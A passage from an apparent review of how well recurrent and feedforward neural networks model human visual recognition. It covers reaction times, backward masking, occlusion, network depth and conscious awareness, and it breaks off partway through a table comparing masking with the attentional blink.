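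The comparison favours networks that are inaccurate at first, so this result is weaker evidence against recurrence than it seems. The error measure is the square root of the average squared difference between the two curves. If people's accuracy at the five deadlines is 10%, 30%, 50%, 60% and 70%, and a network's is 50%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 70%, the error is about 24 percentage points, and nearly nine-tenths of the squared difference comes from the first two deadlines. A network whose first step is a complete sweep, as BLnet's is, will usually be accurate at that step.

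People's accuracy at 500 ms is low partly because they had to move a mouse from the centre of the screen to one of 16 buttons, so someone who had recognised the picture after 200 ms could still miss the beep. The networks make no such movement, so it would be fairer to subtract an estimate of the movement time from each deadline before matching it to model steps. This would probably help the networks with a strong first step. Until someone does this, the good fit shows that CNet's accuracy grows as gradually as people's under these conditions, but it is weak evidence that CNet's slow start resembles anything in the visual system.

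### Uncertainty added up over time

Five or eight steps give a coarse scale of time. In *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023) replaced the stopping rule with a graded measure. They trained a network with lateral excitation and inhibition for 40 steps, or 80 in one task, using a method that pushes its activity towards a stable state. They calculated the training error only from the final state, so the number of steps the network took to settle could vary with the picture.

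They also changed what the outputs mean. Each output counts the evidence for one answer, and together the outputs define a distribution over possible sets of probabilities. When the evidence for one answer is strong, this distribution is narrow and the uncertainty ε is low. When there is little evidence of any kind, it is wide and ε is high. The measure of reaction time is the area under the uncertainty curve:

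ξ = ∫ ε(t) dt, from step 0 to the last step T

A picture with uncertainties of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 over four steps has an area under its uncertainty curve of about 1.7. A picture with uncertainties of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 has an area of 2.5, so the model predicts that people will respond to it more slowly. The researchers did not train the model on human reaction times or fit a threshold.

They tested this on four tasks. The first was to determine whether two dots lay on the same object in an outline drawing. The network's activity started at the dots and spread gradually until it filled the object. Its ξ was higher when the dots were further apart and when the path between them was curved or ran through a narrow part of the object. When the dots were on the same object, ξ correlated with human reaction times at r = 0.31.

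The second task showed a ball above a set of planks and asked which of two baskets it would fall into. The network was right on 84% of new pictures, within the range of human accuracy, and ξ again correlated with human times, at 0.31 across 200 pictures. In the third task, the network had to say whether a path joined two points in a maze. ξ rose steeply with the length of the path (r = 0.84), and people also take longer over longer paths. Junctions along the path slow people down but had no detectable effect on the network. The researchers did not have human times for these mazes, so the path-length result only shows agreement with a known human effect, which is weaker evidence than a direct correlation. In the fourth task, sorting scenes into natural and human-made, ξ correlated with human times at only 0.19.

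A network can be almost perfect at the end of its run and still produce a useful range of reaction times, provided that it needs many steps to get there. The maze network was right on 99% of new mazes, yet ξ varied widely from maze to maze. BLnet_v2 probably failed because one sweep can nearly solve its task, so it finished too early. Connecting two points in a maze takes longer when the path is longer, because the signal spreads from neighbour to neighbour.

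The method gives one number for each picture and does not define when the network answers, so it does not produce a speed-accuracy trade-off or a distribution of reaction times. Goetschalckx and colleagues also had no feedforward control for the reaction times. Their feedforward convolutional networks had done poorly on harder versions of the dots task. A transformer had passed this test, but they left it out because it has no activity over time to measure. The results are good evidence that spreading activity explains some human reaction times, but the study did not compare this explanation with any other.

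### Sampling until one answer wins

All of these networks give the same answer at the same step every time they are shown a given picture, whereas people's answers and reaction times vary. In *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making*, Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) built a network whose responses also vary. RTNet is AlexNet with a distribution of possible values for each weight instead of a single value. At each step it draws a new set of weights at random, passes the picture through once and adds the probability of each answer to a running total for that answer. When one total reaches a threshold, RTNet gives that answer, and the number of passes is its reaction time. This procedure comes from race models in psychology, in which evidence for each possible response builds up separately until one total reaches a threshold.

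Suppose the picture is a handwritten 3, and three passes give the answer 3 probabilities of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6, and the answer 8 probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, RTNet wrongly answers 8 after one pass. With a threshold of 1.5, it answers 3 after three passes, when the totals are 1.6 for 3 and 1.1 for 8. On another trial, the passes might come in a different order, and the answer after one pass would be right. A higher threshold makes chance errors less common but takes more time.

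Accumulating evidence up to a threshold also produces the long tail of slow reaction times. If the threshold is 10 and a picture adds 0.5 per pass on average, the answer comes after 20 passes. With an average of 0.75 it comes after about 13, and with 0.25 after 40. Variation in the quality of the evidence therefore spreads reaction times out more on the slow side.

Rafiei and colleagues showed people noisy handwritten digits from 1 to 8 for 300 ms each. People pressed one of eight keys and then rated their confidence. Half of the digits had more noise, and the instructions stressed speed or accuracy in alternating blocks. The analysis included 60 people, who saw each of 480 digits twice. The researchers also trained 60 copies each of RTNet, CNet, BLnet and MSDNet on clean digits. They then added enough noise to the test images to lower each network's overall accuracy to the human level, and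 set separate thresholds for the speed and accuracy blocks. Matching accuracy this way deals with the ceiling problem more directly than moving the readout to an earlier layer does.

When shown the same picture more than once, people gave different answers on 36% of the pictures and RTNet did so on 20%. The other three networks always gave the same answer. Adding noise to them would make their answers vary too, so this comparison mostly reflects how the researchers built RTNet and is less informative than the remaining results.

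Every network was faster and less accurate in the speed condition, but accuracy fell only slightly (by just over one percentage point for RTNet). Noisier digits slowed all 60 people, 58 of the 60 copies of RTNet and 59 copies of BLnet, but only 36 copies of MSDNet and 23 of CNet. People, RTNet, CNet and BLnet were slower on errors than on correct answers, while MSDNet was faster on errors.

RTNet matched the shape of human reaction time distributions better than BLnet did. Human times were skewed to the right, as usual, and the skew was stronger for easy digits and when the instructions stressed accuracy. RTNet showed the same pattern. BLnet's distributions often had two peaks and were skewed to the left. BLnet runs for only eight steps, so it can produce at most eight different times. If pictures that never reach the threshold are all assigned the last step, they would also pile up at the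 slow end. Both problems could result from the short run, so a network like BLresnet34, which stays stable well beyond eight steps, would be a better test of what lateral connections can do.

### Predicting single digits

Rafiei and colleagues also correlated each network's times with each person's, picture by picture. As a share of the noise ceiling, the correlation was 79.6% for RTNet, 64.4% for BLnet, 50% for MSDNet and 20.3% for CNet. These figures pool data from the easy and noisy digits and the two instructions, so part of the correlation comes from the conditions, which affect people and networks alike. Within single conditions the correlations were lower, but RTNet still predicted people's times significantly better than BLnet in all four.

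CNet's low score here is surprising after its success with deadlines, but the two results do not conflict. The tasks were very different, one using photographs and the other noisy digits, and the researchers retrained the networks for each. The deadline tests measured how average accuracy grows with time, and CNet can match this growth without predicting which pictures take people longest. BLnet is fairly good at ranking pictures by how long people take, but it matches the accuracy curve poorly. The table shows what each network has reproduced.

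| Network | Recurrence in the visual layers | Ranks pictures by human speed | Speed-accuracy trade-off | Skewed distribution of times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLnet | Lateral | Yes, for animacy and for digits; the retrained version fails on animacy | Yes, but a similar network fits human accuracy at deadlines poorly | No; often two peaks, with the tail on the fast side |
| Network with summed uncertainty | Lateral | Yes, modestly, in three tasks | Not tested | Not tested |
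| CNet | None | Poorly, for digits | Yes, with the best fit to human accuracy at deadlines | Right skew, but the wrong shape |
| RTNet | None | Yes, best of the four networks tested on digits | Yes, for digits | Yes |

### Whether the loops are needed

RTNet is the only network in the table that reproduces all three patterns, and its visual layers have no recurrent connections. Human-like reaction times therefore don't require recurrence in the layers that recognise the image, at least for noisy digits. Rafiei and colleagues point out that RTNet's running totals can be thought of as a recurrent network, since each total depends on its value one step earlier. This recurrence is in the decision stage, and in the human brain they locate such accumulation in parietal, frontal and subcortical areas.

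According to Rafiei and colleagues, signals take 70–100 ms to reach the top of the visual system, while decisions take from hundreds of milliseconds to a few seconds. A single sweep with early exits, as in MSDNet, is too short to account for such large differences in decision time between pictures, so some processing has to repeat. In RTNet, answers are slow when the evidence is noisy and the network has to average more of it. Spoerer and colleagues reject this explanation for their own model, in which answers are slow when the picture needs more computation. They argue that there is little biological or computational justification for separating a feedforward recogniser from an accumulator.

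These explanations make different predictions for a picture that the first sweep consistently gets wrong. If RTNet's passes give the right answer an average probability of 0.4 and a wrong one 0.5, more passes make it more likely to settle on the wrong answer. Averaging removes chance errors but not systematic ones, whereas recurrent processing can change the representation itself, as the attractor network of Tang and colleagues did when it completed partly visible objects. Noisy digits suit RTNet because most of their difficulty is random, so objects with large parts missing would be a harder test. If people given more time recover objects that RTNet keeps getting wrong however many passes it makes, they must be using that time for more than averaging.

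To test this, one could run RTNet and a stable recurrent network on the same incomplete objects under a set of deadlines, with accuracy matched at the longest. Human participants should respond by key press and choose among a few categories, so that finding the button does not take up most of the shortest deadline.

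## What a matched curve shows about a network's processing stages

A match between a recurrent network's masking curve and the human one does not by itself show that the network's first step corresponds to the brain's first pass of signals and its later steps to the brain's recurrent phase. That inference combines two premises. The first is that a mask spares the brain's first pass and cuts off the recurrent processing after it, and the second is that the network loses accuracy to a mask much as people do.

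The claim about the brain is an assumption for photographs of objects, but the reasoning would be weak even if the claim were certain. A drop in accuracy under masking shows that people needed the time the mask took away. A recurrent network uses time to repeat its computation, but a feedforward network can do as much computation by having more layers. If a shallow feedforward network resembles masked people and a deep one resembles unmasked people, a recurrent network's match to the same data gives no special support to recurrence.

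### Turning loops into layers

In a ResNet, each block adds a change to the activity that the skip connection carries past it. Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, wrote this as

h(t) = h(t−1) + K[ h(t−1) ]

where h is the activity and K is the computation in the block. If t counts layers, the formula describes a ResNet whose blocks all have the same weights. If t counts steps in time, it describes a single layer with a loop back to itself. Suppose K halves its input. An activity of 1 becomes 1.5, then 2.25, then 3.375, whether it passes through three layers or goes three times round one loop.

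The blocks of an ordinary ResNet have different weights. To test how much this matters, Liao and Poggio trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and made some of them reuse the same weights at every step. These networks kept most of their accuracy with far fewer weights. One with two stages and loops within and between them did better than ResNets that had more weights and no sharing. The networks generally did worse unless each step had its own normalisation statistics, as in BLnet, so the sharing was not quite complete. Liao and Poggio conjecture that very deep networks work well because they imitate recurrent computation. Their experiment supports the weaker claim that, on small pictures, one repeated computation can do nearly as well as a series of different ones.

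*Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020) explains that any recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps can be unrolled, as in training, into a feedforward network that produces the same output for the same input. But a deep feedforward network can be folded into a recurrent one only if it applies the same function repeatedly.

The unrolled twin needs many more units than the recurrent network because it has separate units for every time step, and its depth is fixed. If each copy has its own weights, as in B-U, the unrolled BLnet, the twin also has many more weights to learn.

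The brain has too few areas and too little time to work as a very deep feedforward network. Liao and Poggio point out that ResNets have as many as 1,202 layers, while the route from the retina to the inferior temporal cortex has about half a dozen areas. At roughly 10 ms a layer, a single pass through a 152-layer network would take about 1.5 seconds, but useful information reaches the inferior temporal cortex in about 100 ms. Anatomy and recordings, such as those of late figure-ground signals in V1, already give good reason to think that the brain is recurrent. But a recurrent network and its feedforward twin are equally accurate on every picture, so a match in accuracy cannot add to the evidence for recurrence.

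A masked trial complicates the equivalence, because Liao and Poggio's formula takes the picture as input at the start and nothing afterwards. If a mask subtracts 2 from the unit described above at the second step, the unit's activity falls from 2.25 to 0.25 and ends at 0.375. To reproduce this, the three-layer network needs a second input, at its second layer, for the mask. An ordinary feedforward network has no such input, so researchers who compare one with people on masked trials usually leave the mask out of the simulation.

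### Occluded objects and a folded ResNet

In *Beyond core object recognition*, Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues (2019) studied how people recognize objects partly covered by black discs. Fifteen people saw a camel, a deer, a car or a motorcycle for 34 ms, with none, 60% or 80% of it hidden. On half of the trials, a rapid series of textures began 17 ms after the picture disappeared, so the SOA was 51 ms. The fully visible objects had discs around them so that the presence of discs alone could not explain a difference. The researchers recorded magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, and trained classifiers on the recordings to tell the objects apart.

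Without a mask, the classifiers succeeded from 79 ms for visible objects and did best at 139 ms. With 60% of the object hidden, they succeeded from 123 ms and did best at 199 ms. The mask made no significant difference to the classifiers' accuracy for visible objects, but it lowered their accuracy significantly between 185 and 237 ms for objects 60% hidden. In a separate experiment, sixteen people named the objects, and the mask lowered their accuracy only when discs covered part of the object.

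Rajaei and colleagues conclude that hidden objects need recurrent processing and that masks disrupt it. The delay is good evidence that hidden objects take longer to process. To check whether the discs had only weakened the signal, the team also trained the classifiers on visible objects and tested them on hidden ones, and vice versa. The results looked more like a delayed signal than a weakened one.

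The evidence from the mask is weaker. When a mask followed a hidden object, the classifiers could not identify the object significantly better than chance at any time. Because the recordings contained no detectable trace of a first pass, they can't show that the mask left it intact and removed a later one. The mask had no effect on visible objects, but, as in other experiments with easy pictures, this may only mean that people had more information than they needed to choose among just four objects.

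Rajaei and colleagues made a recurrent model by treating a 152-layer ResNet as five layers with loops, so that each series of blocks counted as repeated passes through one layer. The folded network has about 60 million weights, like the original ResNet, so the passes do not appear to share weights. When the whole object was visible, this network and AlexNet both did as well as people. When discs covered part of the object, AlexNet did much worse than people, while the folded ResNet reached the human level after 13 passes for objects that were 60% hidden and 43 passes for objects that were 80% hidden. Its responses to the partly hidden objects, unlike AlexNet's, also correlated with the MEG recordings.

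This comparison cannot separate the effect of recurrence from the effect of depth, because AlexNet has eight layers and the folded ResNet has 152. Rajaei and colleagues accept that their network may be equivalent to a very deep feedforward one, and they identify the number of nonlinear operations as the key to good performance. The passes are also hard to match to the timing of brain activity. Liao and Poggio estimate that one step of a recurrent model corresponds to 20–50 ms, so 13 passes would last at least 260 ms, but the MEG signal for hidden objects peaked at 199 ms.

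### Masked people and shallow networks

Loke, Seijdel and colleagues (2022), in *A critical test of deep convolutional neural networks*, explicitly used the depth of feedforward networks as a stand-in for recurrence. Their human data came from an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, which used the five categories for which Sörensen and colleagues later trained a readout. Each of 120 objects appeared on plain grey and on three backgrounds of increasing complexity. According to *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, the features extracted in the first sweep seem to be enough for an isolated object, but a cluttered scene may need further rounds of processing to separate the object from its surroundings. If a mask prevents those rounds, it should do more harm on more complex backgrounds.

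People were nearly perfect on every background without a mask, but did worse on the more complex backgrounds when a mask followed the picture. Loke and colleagues gave the same pictures, without masks, to ResNets with 4, 6, 10, 18 and 34 layers, training ten copies of each from different random starting weights. ResNet-34 was nearly perfect on every background, like unmasked people. ResNet-10 did worse on the two most complex backgrounds than on the simplest patterned one, like masked people. The 4- and 6-layer networks did badly on every background.

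Loke and colleagues conclude that a mask makes people perform like a shallower network. This is a fair description of the accuracies, but the match is loose. By the researchers' own threshold, ResNet-10's accuracy on plain grey did not differ significantly from its accuracy on any of the patterned backgrounds. They also tested five depths, so it is unsurprising that one had an accuracy between near-perfect and poor, where an effect of background can be seen.

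They then tested whether depth could account for brain activity. They used EEG recordings of 59 people to measure how much brain responses differed between kinds of picture, and tried to predict these differences from the layers of each network. They expected deeper networks to predict better only on unmasked trials. The three deepest networks predicted the unmasked recordings better than the other two between about 90 and 250 ms. But they also did better on masked trials, from about 90 to 122 ms and from about 174 to 237 ms.

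Adding layers from the second half of these networks did not improve the predictions. ResNet-34 fit the recordings best with its first nine layers, so most of the depth that made it as accurate as people viewing unmasked images matched nothing detectable in the recordings. All the networks' predictions were far below the noise ceiling. Loke and colleagues still conclude that ResNets capture some of human recurrent processing, and suggest that better models need inhibition and multiplicative interactions, which these networks lack.

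Loke and colleagues found that the networks explained unmasked recordings better than masked ones from about 98 ms, with the largest difference at about 200 ms. They infer that brain activity is purely feedforward until 98 ms and that recurrence begins then. But as with the timing that Xie and colleagues reported, the difference begins at about the earliest moment a mask could have any effect, whatever it disrupted.

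### Size and depth

In *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025) gave recurrent networks a fairer chance to show an advantage. They recruited 231 people online and kept the data from 218. Each picture belonged to one of eight categories and appeared for 50 ms, with or without a mask. Sixteen manipulations, such as covering or deleting parts of the object or adding clutter, made the pictures harder to recognise. They then tested fifteen networks, some feedforward and some with lateral or top-down loops. For two recurrent families, they included feedforward versions with extra layers to match the number of weights in recurrent members.

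Networks with loops did better than the small feedforward networks they were based on, but about as well as feedforward networks of similar size. Across all fifteen networks, accuracy correlated with the number of weights (r = 0.69). After the researchers controlled for size, loops made no significant difference (p = 0.34). Size also predicted how closely the manipulations that were hard for a network matched those that were hard for people. VGG16, a large feedforward network with 110 million weights, was the best on both measures.

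Maniquet and colleagues expected recurrent networks to resemble people more on unmasked trials than on masked ones, because people have time for recurrence when there is no mask. They found no such difference, but their data were not well suited to detecting one, because both kinds of trial gave similar rankings of the manipulations. The larger recurrent networks, which had more loops and weights, were better at the task but confused categories in a less human-like way (r = −0.84). The feedforward networks' confusions did not show this trend.

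The results count against any general claim that recurrence makes a network more human-like, but they don't settle what a mask does. Only the people saw masks, and the researchers took each network's answer at a single step. If masks remove later processing, masked people's answers should resemble a network's answers at an early step, and unmasked people's answers should resemble those at a late step. The researchers could have tested this with the recurrent networks. The measure of size also mixes size with depth, since VGG16 is both large and deep.

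Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, separated depth from the number of weights. They trained 23 networks to name both items in pictures of two overlapping pieces of clothing, where the front item hid 50–75% of the one behind it. For each network they calculated the computational depth, the largest number of times an input passes through a set of weights and a nonlinear function before it reaches the output. In a feedforward network, this is the number of layers. Lateral loops can add one pass for each further time step, so a network with four layers and four further steps has a depth of 8.

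Accuracy rose with depth and levelled off beyond a depth of about 8, but it was only weakly related to the number of weights. A feedforward network with twelve convolutional layers did nearly as well as the best recurrent network, which ran for ten steps. When Kang and colleagues made some of the feedforward network's layers share weights, as a loop would, it did slightly worse. They think the deep network had found its own solution rather than an equivalent of a recurrent one, which is evidence against Liao and Poggio's conjecture. Recurrent networks were still far more accurate than feedforward networks with the same number of weights.

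Kang and colleagues also looked for an ability that only recurrent connections could provide. Recurrent networks that named the front item one step before the hidden item recognised the hidden one better than networks that had to name only the hidden one. The researchers call this explaining-away, because a network that has identified the front item can attribute the gaps in the hidden item to it. Recurrent networks that named the hidden item first did worse on it.

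People also benefit from seeing the front object first. In an online test, the 41 of 182 participants who passed the quality checks recognised the hidden object on 76.5% of trials after a preview of the object that would cover it, compared with 72.5% after a preview of another object. But the effect of order also appeared in feedforward networks that identified the front item at an earlier layer than the hidden one. The effect depends on the front item coming first, and recurrent connections are one natural way to arrange this.

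### Stopping a network early and masking it

In all these comparisons, the networks processed clean pictures. Like the other simulations that leave out the mask, these comparisons all rely on the interruption account. The content of the mask cannot affect the results, because the network never receives it.

In people, the content of the mask matters. Tangles of lines impair recognition more than photographs do in the fastest streams, but less in slower ones. A model that simulates masking only by limiting a network's depth cannot reproduce this reversal, because a network of a given depth gives the same answers whatever the mask would have been. It also cannot confuse the target with the mask or blend the two.

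These effects become possible when a network does receive the mask, as in the simulations by Wyatte, Tang and Sörensen and their colleagues. But those simulations did not test a control network without loops on masked images, so they leave the question of depth open. B-U would be a suitable control. BLnet receives a picture at every step, so an unrolled version has an input at every copy, and a modeller could feed the target into the first two copies and the mask into the rest. If B-U gave the same masking curve as BLnet, weight reuse would not be needed to explain the curve. If the curves differed, weight reuse could be the cause, provided the two networks were equally accurate without a mask.

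### Where in the network the mask acts

A matched curve also gives little evidence about which connections the mask disrupts, since masking lowered the networks' accuracy wherever their loops were. The curve records only the final answer, which damage at any layer can make worse.

Maniquet and colleagues tried to tell the types of loop apart with pictures instead of masks. They built networks with a lateral loop in only the first layer, with one in only the last layer, and with top-down loops. Since recurrence in V1 helps to separate figures from their background, they thought a first-layer loop might help with clutter in particular. It did not, and the networks ranked in much the same order on most of the manipulations. The researchers suggest that loops, as modellers currently build them, mainly add computation, much as extra layers do. All the networks had trained on ordinary photographs,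 and training on the difficult pictures might have given the loops more specialised functions.

Comparing loops at the same number of steps can also be misleading, because the networks can still differ in depth. A four-layer network that runs for five steps, with a full sweep at each step, has a depth of 8 if it has only lateral loops. With a top-down connection from the fourth layer to the first, a signal can pass through all four layers again at every step, so the depth is 20. A top-down network might withstand a mask better, or lose more accuracy to it, simply because it does more computation in each step.

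Rajaei and colleagues argue from MEG recordings that the loops involved are mainly local. They trained classifiers on the signal at one moment and tested them at others. With hidden objects, the classifiers generalised widely across time around 200 ms, as expected if a pattern of activity persisted within an area. The strongest signal also stayed over the same part of the head from 110 to 200 ms. But an exchange between neighbouring areas could equally produce persistent activity, and MEG cannot easily distinguish the two. Rajaei and colleagues do not rule out long-range feedback.

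Every unit in a network can be inspected, which gives much better access to its processing than scalp recordings give to the brain's. The lowest layer is the most useful to inspect after the target disappears, because different recurrent loops predict different activity there.

| Where the loops are | Target information in the lowest layer when a blank follows | What a mask changes there |
|---|---|---|
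| Lateral, in the top layer only | Disappears with the target | Nothing |
| Lateral, in every layer | Fades gradually from the target's offset | It fades faster |
| Top-down, reaching the lowest layer | Can return after a delay, when feedback arrives | It returns weaker, or does not return |

These predictions follow from the wiring and assume that the loops carry useful information about the target. The last two cases are hard to tell apart in a network that makes a full sweep at every step, so distinguishing them would require delays on the network's connections. Figure-ground modulation in V1 looks most like the top-down case.

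### Tests that could separate the explanations

Removing one type of connection is the most direct test of whether the mask acts through it, provided that the modeller runs both the intact and the altered network with and without a mask. Suppose a network with lateral and top-down loops gets 80% right when a blank follows the target and 50% right with a mask. Without its top-down loops, it gets 60% right with a blank. If it still gets 50% with the mask, the mask lowers accuracy by 10 points instead of 30, and most of its effect depended on the top-down loops. If it gets 30% with the mask, the drop is still 30 points and the mask acts on something else. Accuracy near chance or near 100% would distort these differences, so d′ would be a better scale.

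Setting the loops' weights to zero after training impairs the rest of the network, as it did in LVis. Training a second network without the loops avoids this, but that network may learn a different solution and will usually have less depth. Doing both would show whether the conclusion holds under each method. A third option is to block a connection only from the time step when the mask arrives. Liao and Poggio's general scheme allows this because each connection can change or switch off between two chosen steps.

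Layer-by-layer decoding would show where the loss of target information begins. A modeller trains a classifier on each layer at each step to identify the target, then compares masked trials with trials that have a blank in place of the mask. Decoding shows that a layer contains information about the target but not that later layers use it, so it helps to alter the layer's activity as well. Kang and colleagues did this with images of overlapping clothes. After the first step, they replaced the state of a recurrent network with that of an identical network that had received the same hidden item behind a different front item. The network then recognised the hidden item less well, especially when they replaced the state of the lower layers, but its recognition of the front item hardly changed.

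The same operation could be used to study masking by running a masked trial and replacing the state of one layer at a time with its state from the matching blank trial. If restoring a lower layer recovers recognition of the target, the mask disrupted processing there. If recognition recovers only when the top layer is restored, competition near the output is the more likely cause.

Researchers could also test whether a model predicts which pictures a mask harms. This is a harder test than matching an average curve, but like Tang and colleagues' masking index, it needs a correction for how hard each picture is without a mask. Suppose people recognise one picture on 90% of trials without a mask and 50% with one, and another on 60% without and 50% with. Masked accuracy is the same for both, but the mask lowers accuracy by 40 points for the first picture and 10 for the second. Without a mask,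 almost any good network will do worse on the second picture, as people do, and Maniquet and colleagues found this kind of agreement for whole manipulations. The test should therefore require the network to predict how much the mask lowers accuracy for each picture.

Patterns of mistakes add further detail but are noisy. In one study, the human pattern of confusions had a split-half reliability of only 0.43 with masks and 0.36 without, so even an excellent model could correlate poorly with it. Measuring the pattern reliably would take many more trials per picture than a typical masking study collects.

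The last test is what a network does after a brief target disappears. In Liao and Poggio's formula, a ResNet with shared weights is a loop that receives the picture once and keeps processing without it. BLresnet34, however, barely improves after a brief target goes off. Two recurrent networks can therefore differ in the processing that a mask is supposed to interrupt, even if their masking curves are similar.

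A modeller can measure the processing that continues after the target disappears by showing the target for one or two steps, following it with a blank and recording accuracy at every later step. If masks work by interrupting this processing, they should do the most harm to the pictures whose accuracy rises most during the blank, and a mask that arrives after accuracy has stopped rising should do almost no harm. If accuracy doesn't rise after the target disappears but a mask still lowers it, the mask must be acting in some other way, such as through competition between the two pictures.

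## What a matched curve shows about awareness

Suppose a network passes those tests, and removing its connections one type at a time shows that a mask lowers its accuracy by cutting short the recurrent processing of the target. Lamme ties recurrent processing to conscious seeing, so it is tempting to continue to a conclusion about awareness:

1. In people, a mask abolishes awareness of the target.
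2. The mask does this by removing recurrent processing.
3. In the network, the mask also removes recurrent processing.
4. Therefore the network's recurrence does what awareness depends on in people.

The conclusion could mean that the loops carry out a computation people need in order to be aware of a picture. A much bolder reading is that the network is aware of the target when no mask follows. Neither reading follows strictly from the premises, because recurrence in the visual cortex may do several jobs, such as strengthening a weak signal and grouping the parts of a figure, and a mask would stop them all at once. The network's loops might do one of these jobs while awareness depends on another.

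Modellers can check the claim about the network with those tests, but it needs rewording, because the loops in a masked network keep running and process mostly the mask. The same is presumably true in the brain, since people usually see the mask clearly. The mask therefore replaces the target in the recurrent processing rather than stopping that processing. Even with this rewording, the claim is false for any network in which the mask only interferes with the final readout.

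### Being right and reporting that one saw

The claim that masks abolish awareness is safest when a mask lowers d′ to 0 and observers also say they saw nothing. Simulations do not test this claim, because modellers score a network on its accuracy or on the strength of its output for the right category, and people can be accurate about a target they say they did not see.

*Distinct cortical codes and temporal dynamics for conscious and unconscious percepts* measured accuracy and reported awareness separately. A tilted line appeared briefly at one of eight positions, and the researchers adjusted the contrast of the mask so that each person saw the line on about half of the trials. People chose a position, judged whether their choice was right, and said whether they had seen the line. Even when they reported not seeing it, they located it more accurately than chance. Psychologists compare this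 to blindsight, a rare condition in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex can respond correctly to things they say they cannot see.

Some researchers doubt that such targets are really unseen. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* describes studies in which the gap between accuracy and awareness seems to disappear when people can choose among four answers, from "no experience" to "clear experience". When the only options are "seen" and "not seen", a cautious person may report a faint glimpse as "not seen". If this is the whole explanation, accuracy is a better guide to awareness than it first seems, and scoring networks on accuracy misses little. But masking studies differ on how closely accuracy matches reported awareness. According to the review *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness*, people may need a stronger or longer stimulus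 to report seeing it than to answer correctly about it, perhaps because visual experience takes longer to form.

### Two delays with the same accuracy

A U-shaped masking curve allows a more controlled comparison because accuracy can be the same at an SOA on each side of the dip. In an invented example, people identify a shape on 70% of trials at SOAs of both 30 ms and 100 ms, but say they saw it on 40% of trials at 30 ms and 55% at 100 ms. A difference in accuracy could not then explain a difference in brain activity between the two SOAs.

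Lau and Passingham (2006), in *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, used metacontrast to find conditions in which people discriminated the targets equally well but differed in how often they reported seeing them. Using fMRI, they found more activity in area 46, a part of the prefrontal cortex, when people reported seeing the targets more often. Further analysis suggested that the difference in timing between the stimuli did not cause this activity. They concluded that the prefrontal cortex is important for the subjective side of conscious perception.

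This is awkward for Lamme, who sees no reason why activity in the frontal lobe should make processing conscious. He could reply that people who report seeing more may also judge and report what they saw differently, and that the frontal activity reflects that judgement. *The human visual system differentially represents subjectively and objectively invisible stimuli* also supports his view. After the researchers statistically removed the part of the brain response that varied with mask contrast, reported visibility still went with clearer face and house signals in the higher visual areas. Neither result shows which activity produces the experience, but together they make it hard to treat frontal activity as the only difference between seen and unseen targets.

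Other researchers have questioned whether Lau and Passingham matched performance. The task was to say which of two targets had appeared, and a bias towards one answer lowers the percentage correct without lowering sensitivity (d′). Suppose that at one SOA a person correctly identifies 69% of squares and 69% of diamonds, which gives a d′ of about 1. At another SOA she favours "square" and correctly identifies 93% of squares and 45% of diamonds. Her overall accuracy is still 69%, but her d′ is about 1.35. If she also reports seeing more at the second SOA, this may simply be because her sensitivity is higher there.

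Balsdon and Azzopardi, in *Absolute and relative blindsight*, repeated the experiment and found that the effect disappeared when they measured performance with a two-alternative forced choice, a task designed to remove such bias. Jannati and Di Lollo (2012), in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, also traced the effect to observers' criteria. This could happen if observers mean different things by "seen" at the two SOAs. The target may look like part of the mask at the short SOA and like a separate flash at the longer one, and observers may count only the separate flash as seeing the target.

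*Who's afraid of response bias?* responds to Balsdon and Azzopardi by arguing that too much concern with avoiding criterion effects can itself mislead, although it accepts that response bias is a serious problem in studies of consciousness. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, lists one replication, by Maniscalco and Lau in 2016, as successful. The effect is therefore plausible but contested, and not a firm target for modellers.

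To reproduce a difference in awareness at equal sensitivity, a network would need a U-shaped masking curve, which none of the recognition networks has yet shown. It would also need a second output for "seen" or "not seen" besides the category label, and this output would have to differ between two SOAs where sensitivity is the same.

The last requirement is fairly easy to meet. Suppose a network chooses between two shapes in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them, and reports "seen" whenever either probability is above 0.9. At the short SOA, it assigns the right answer a probability of 0.7 on every trial, so it is right 70% of the time and never reports "seen". At the long SOA, it assigns the right answer a probability of 1.0 on 40% of trials and 0.5 on the rest, so it is still right 70% of the time but reports "seen" on 40% of trials. The difference comes from how the evidence varies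 between trials and from a threshold that the modeller chose. Matching people's reports of seeing would therefore be a better test of a model than matching accuracy alone, but it would not give us a reason to think that the network saw the target.

### Masking and the attentional blink

People also miss targets in the attentional blink, when they fail to report the second of two targets in a rapid stream. Supporters of global workspace theory and Lamme both expect the blink to leave much of the local recurrence between visual areas intact, whereas a mask should disrupt it. If they are right, people can fail to report a target while keeping the recurrence that Lamme considers sufficient for seeing it.

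Earlier comparisons of masking and the attentional blink were hard to interpret because masks usually impaired people's performance much more than the blink did. Noorman, Stein and colleagues (2025) removed this difference in *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms*. Thirty people watched a rapid stream of red shapes that contained two black targets, and reported whether each target contained a Kanizsa triangle, an illusory triangle that people see between three disks with a wedge cut out of each.

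In the masked condition, the second target came 900 ms after the first, and three masks followed it. In the blink condition, the second target came 200 or 300 ms after the first, and no masks followed it. The researchers adjusted the contrast of the masks until people did equally well in the two conditions. People's confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones equally well in both.

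Noorman and colleagues then trained classifiers to detect features of the target from EEG recordings and used each feature as a marker for a stage of processing.

| Feature decoded | Time after the target | Presumed stage | With a mask | In the blink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local contrast | 75–95 ms | Feedforward sweep | Slightly weaker | No detectable change |
| Aligned edges | 140–190 ms | Lateral recurrence | Weaker | Weaker, but less so |
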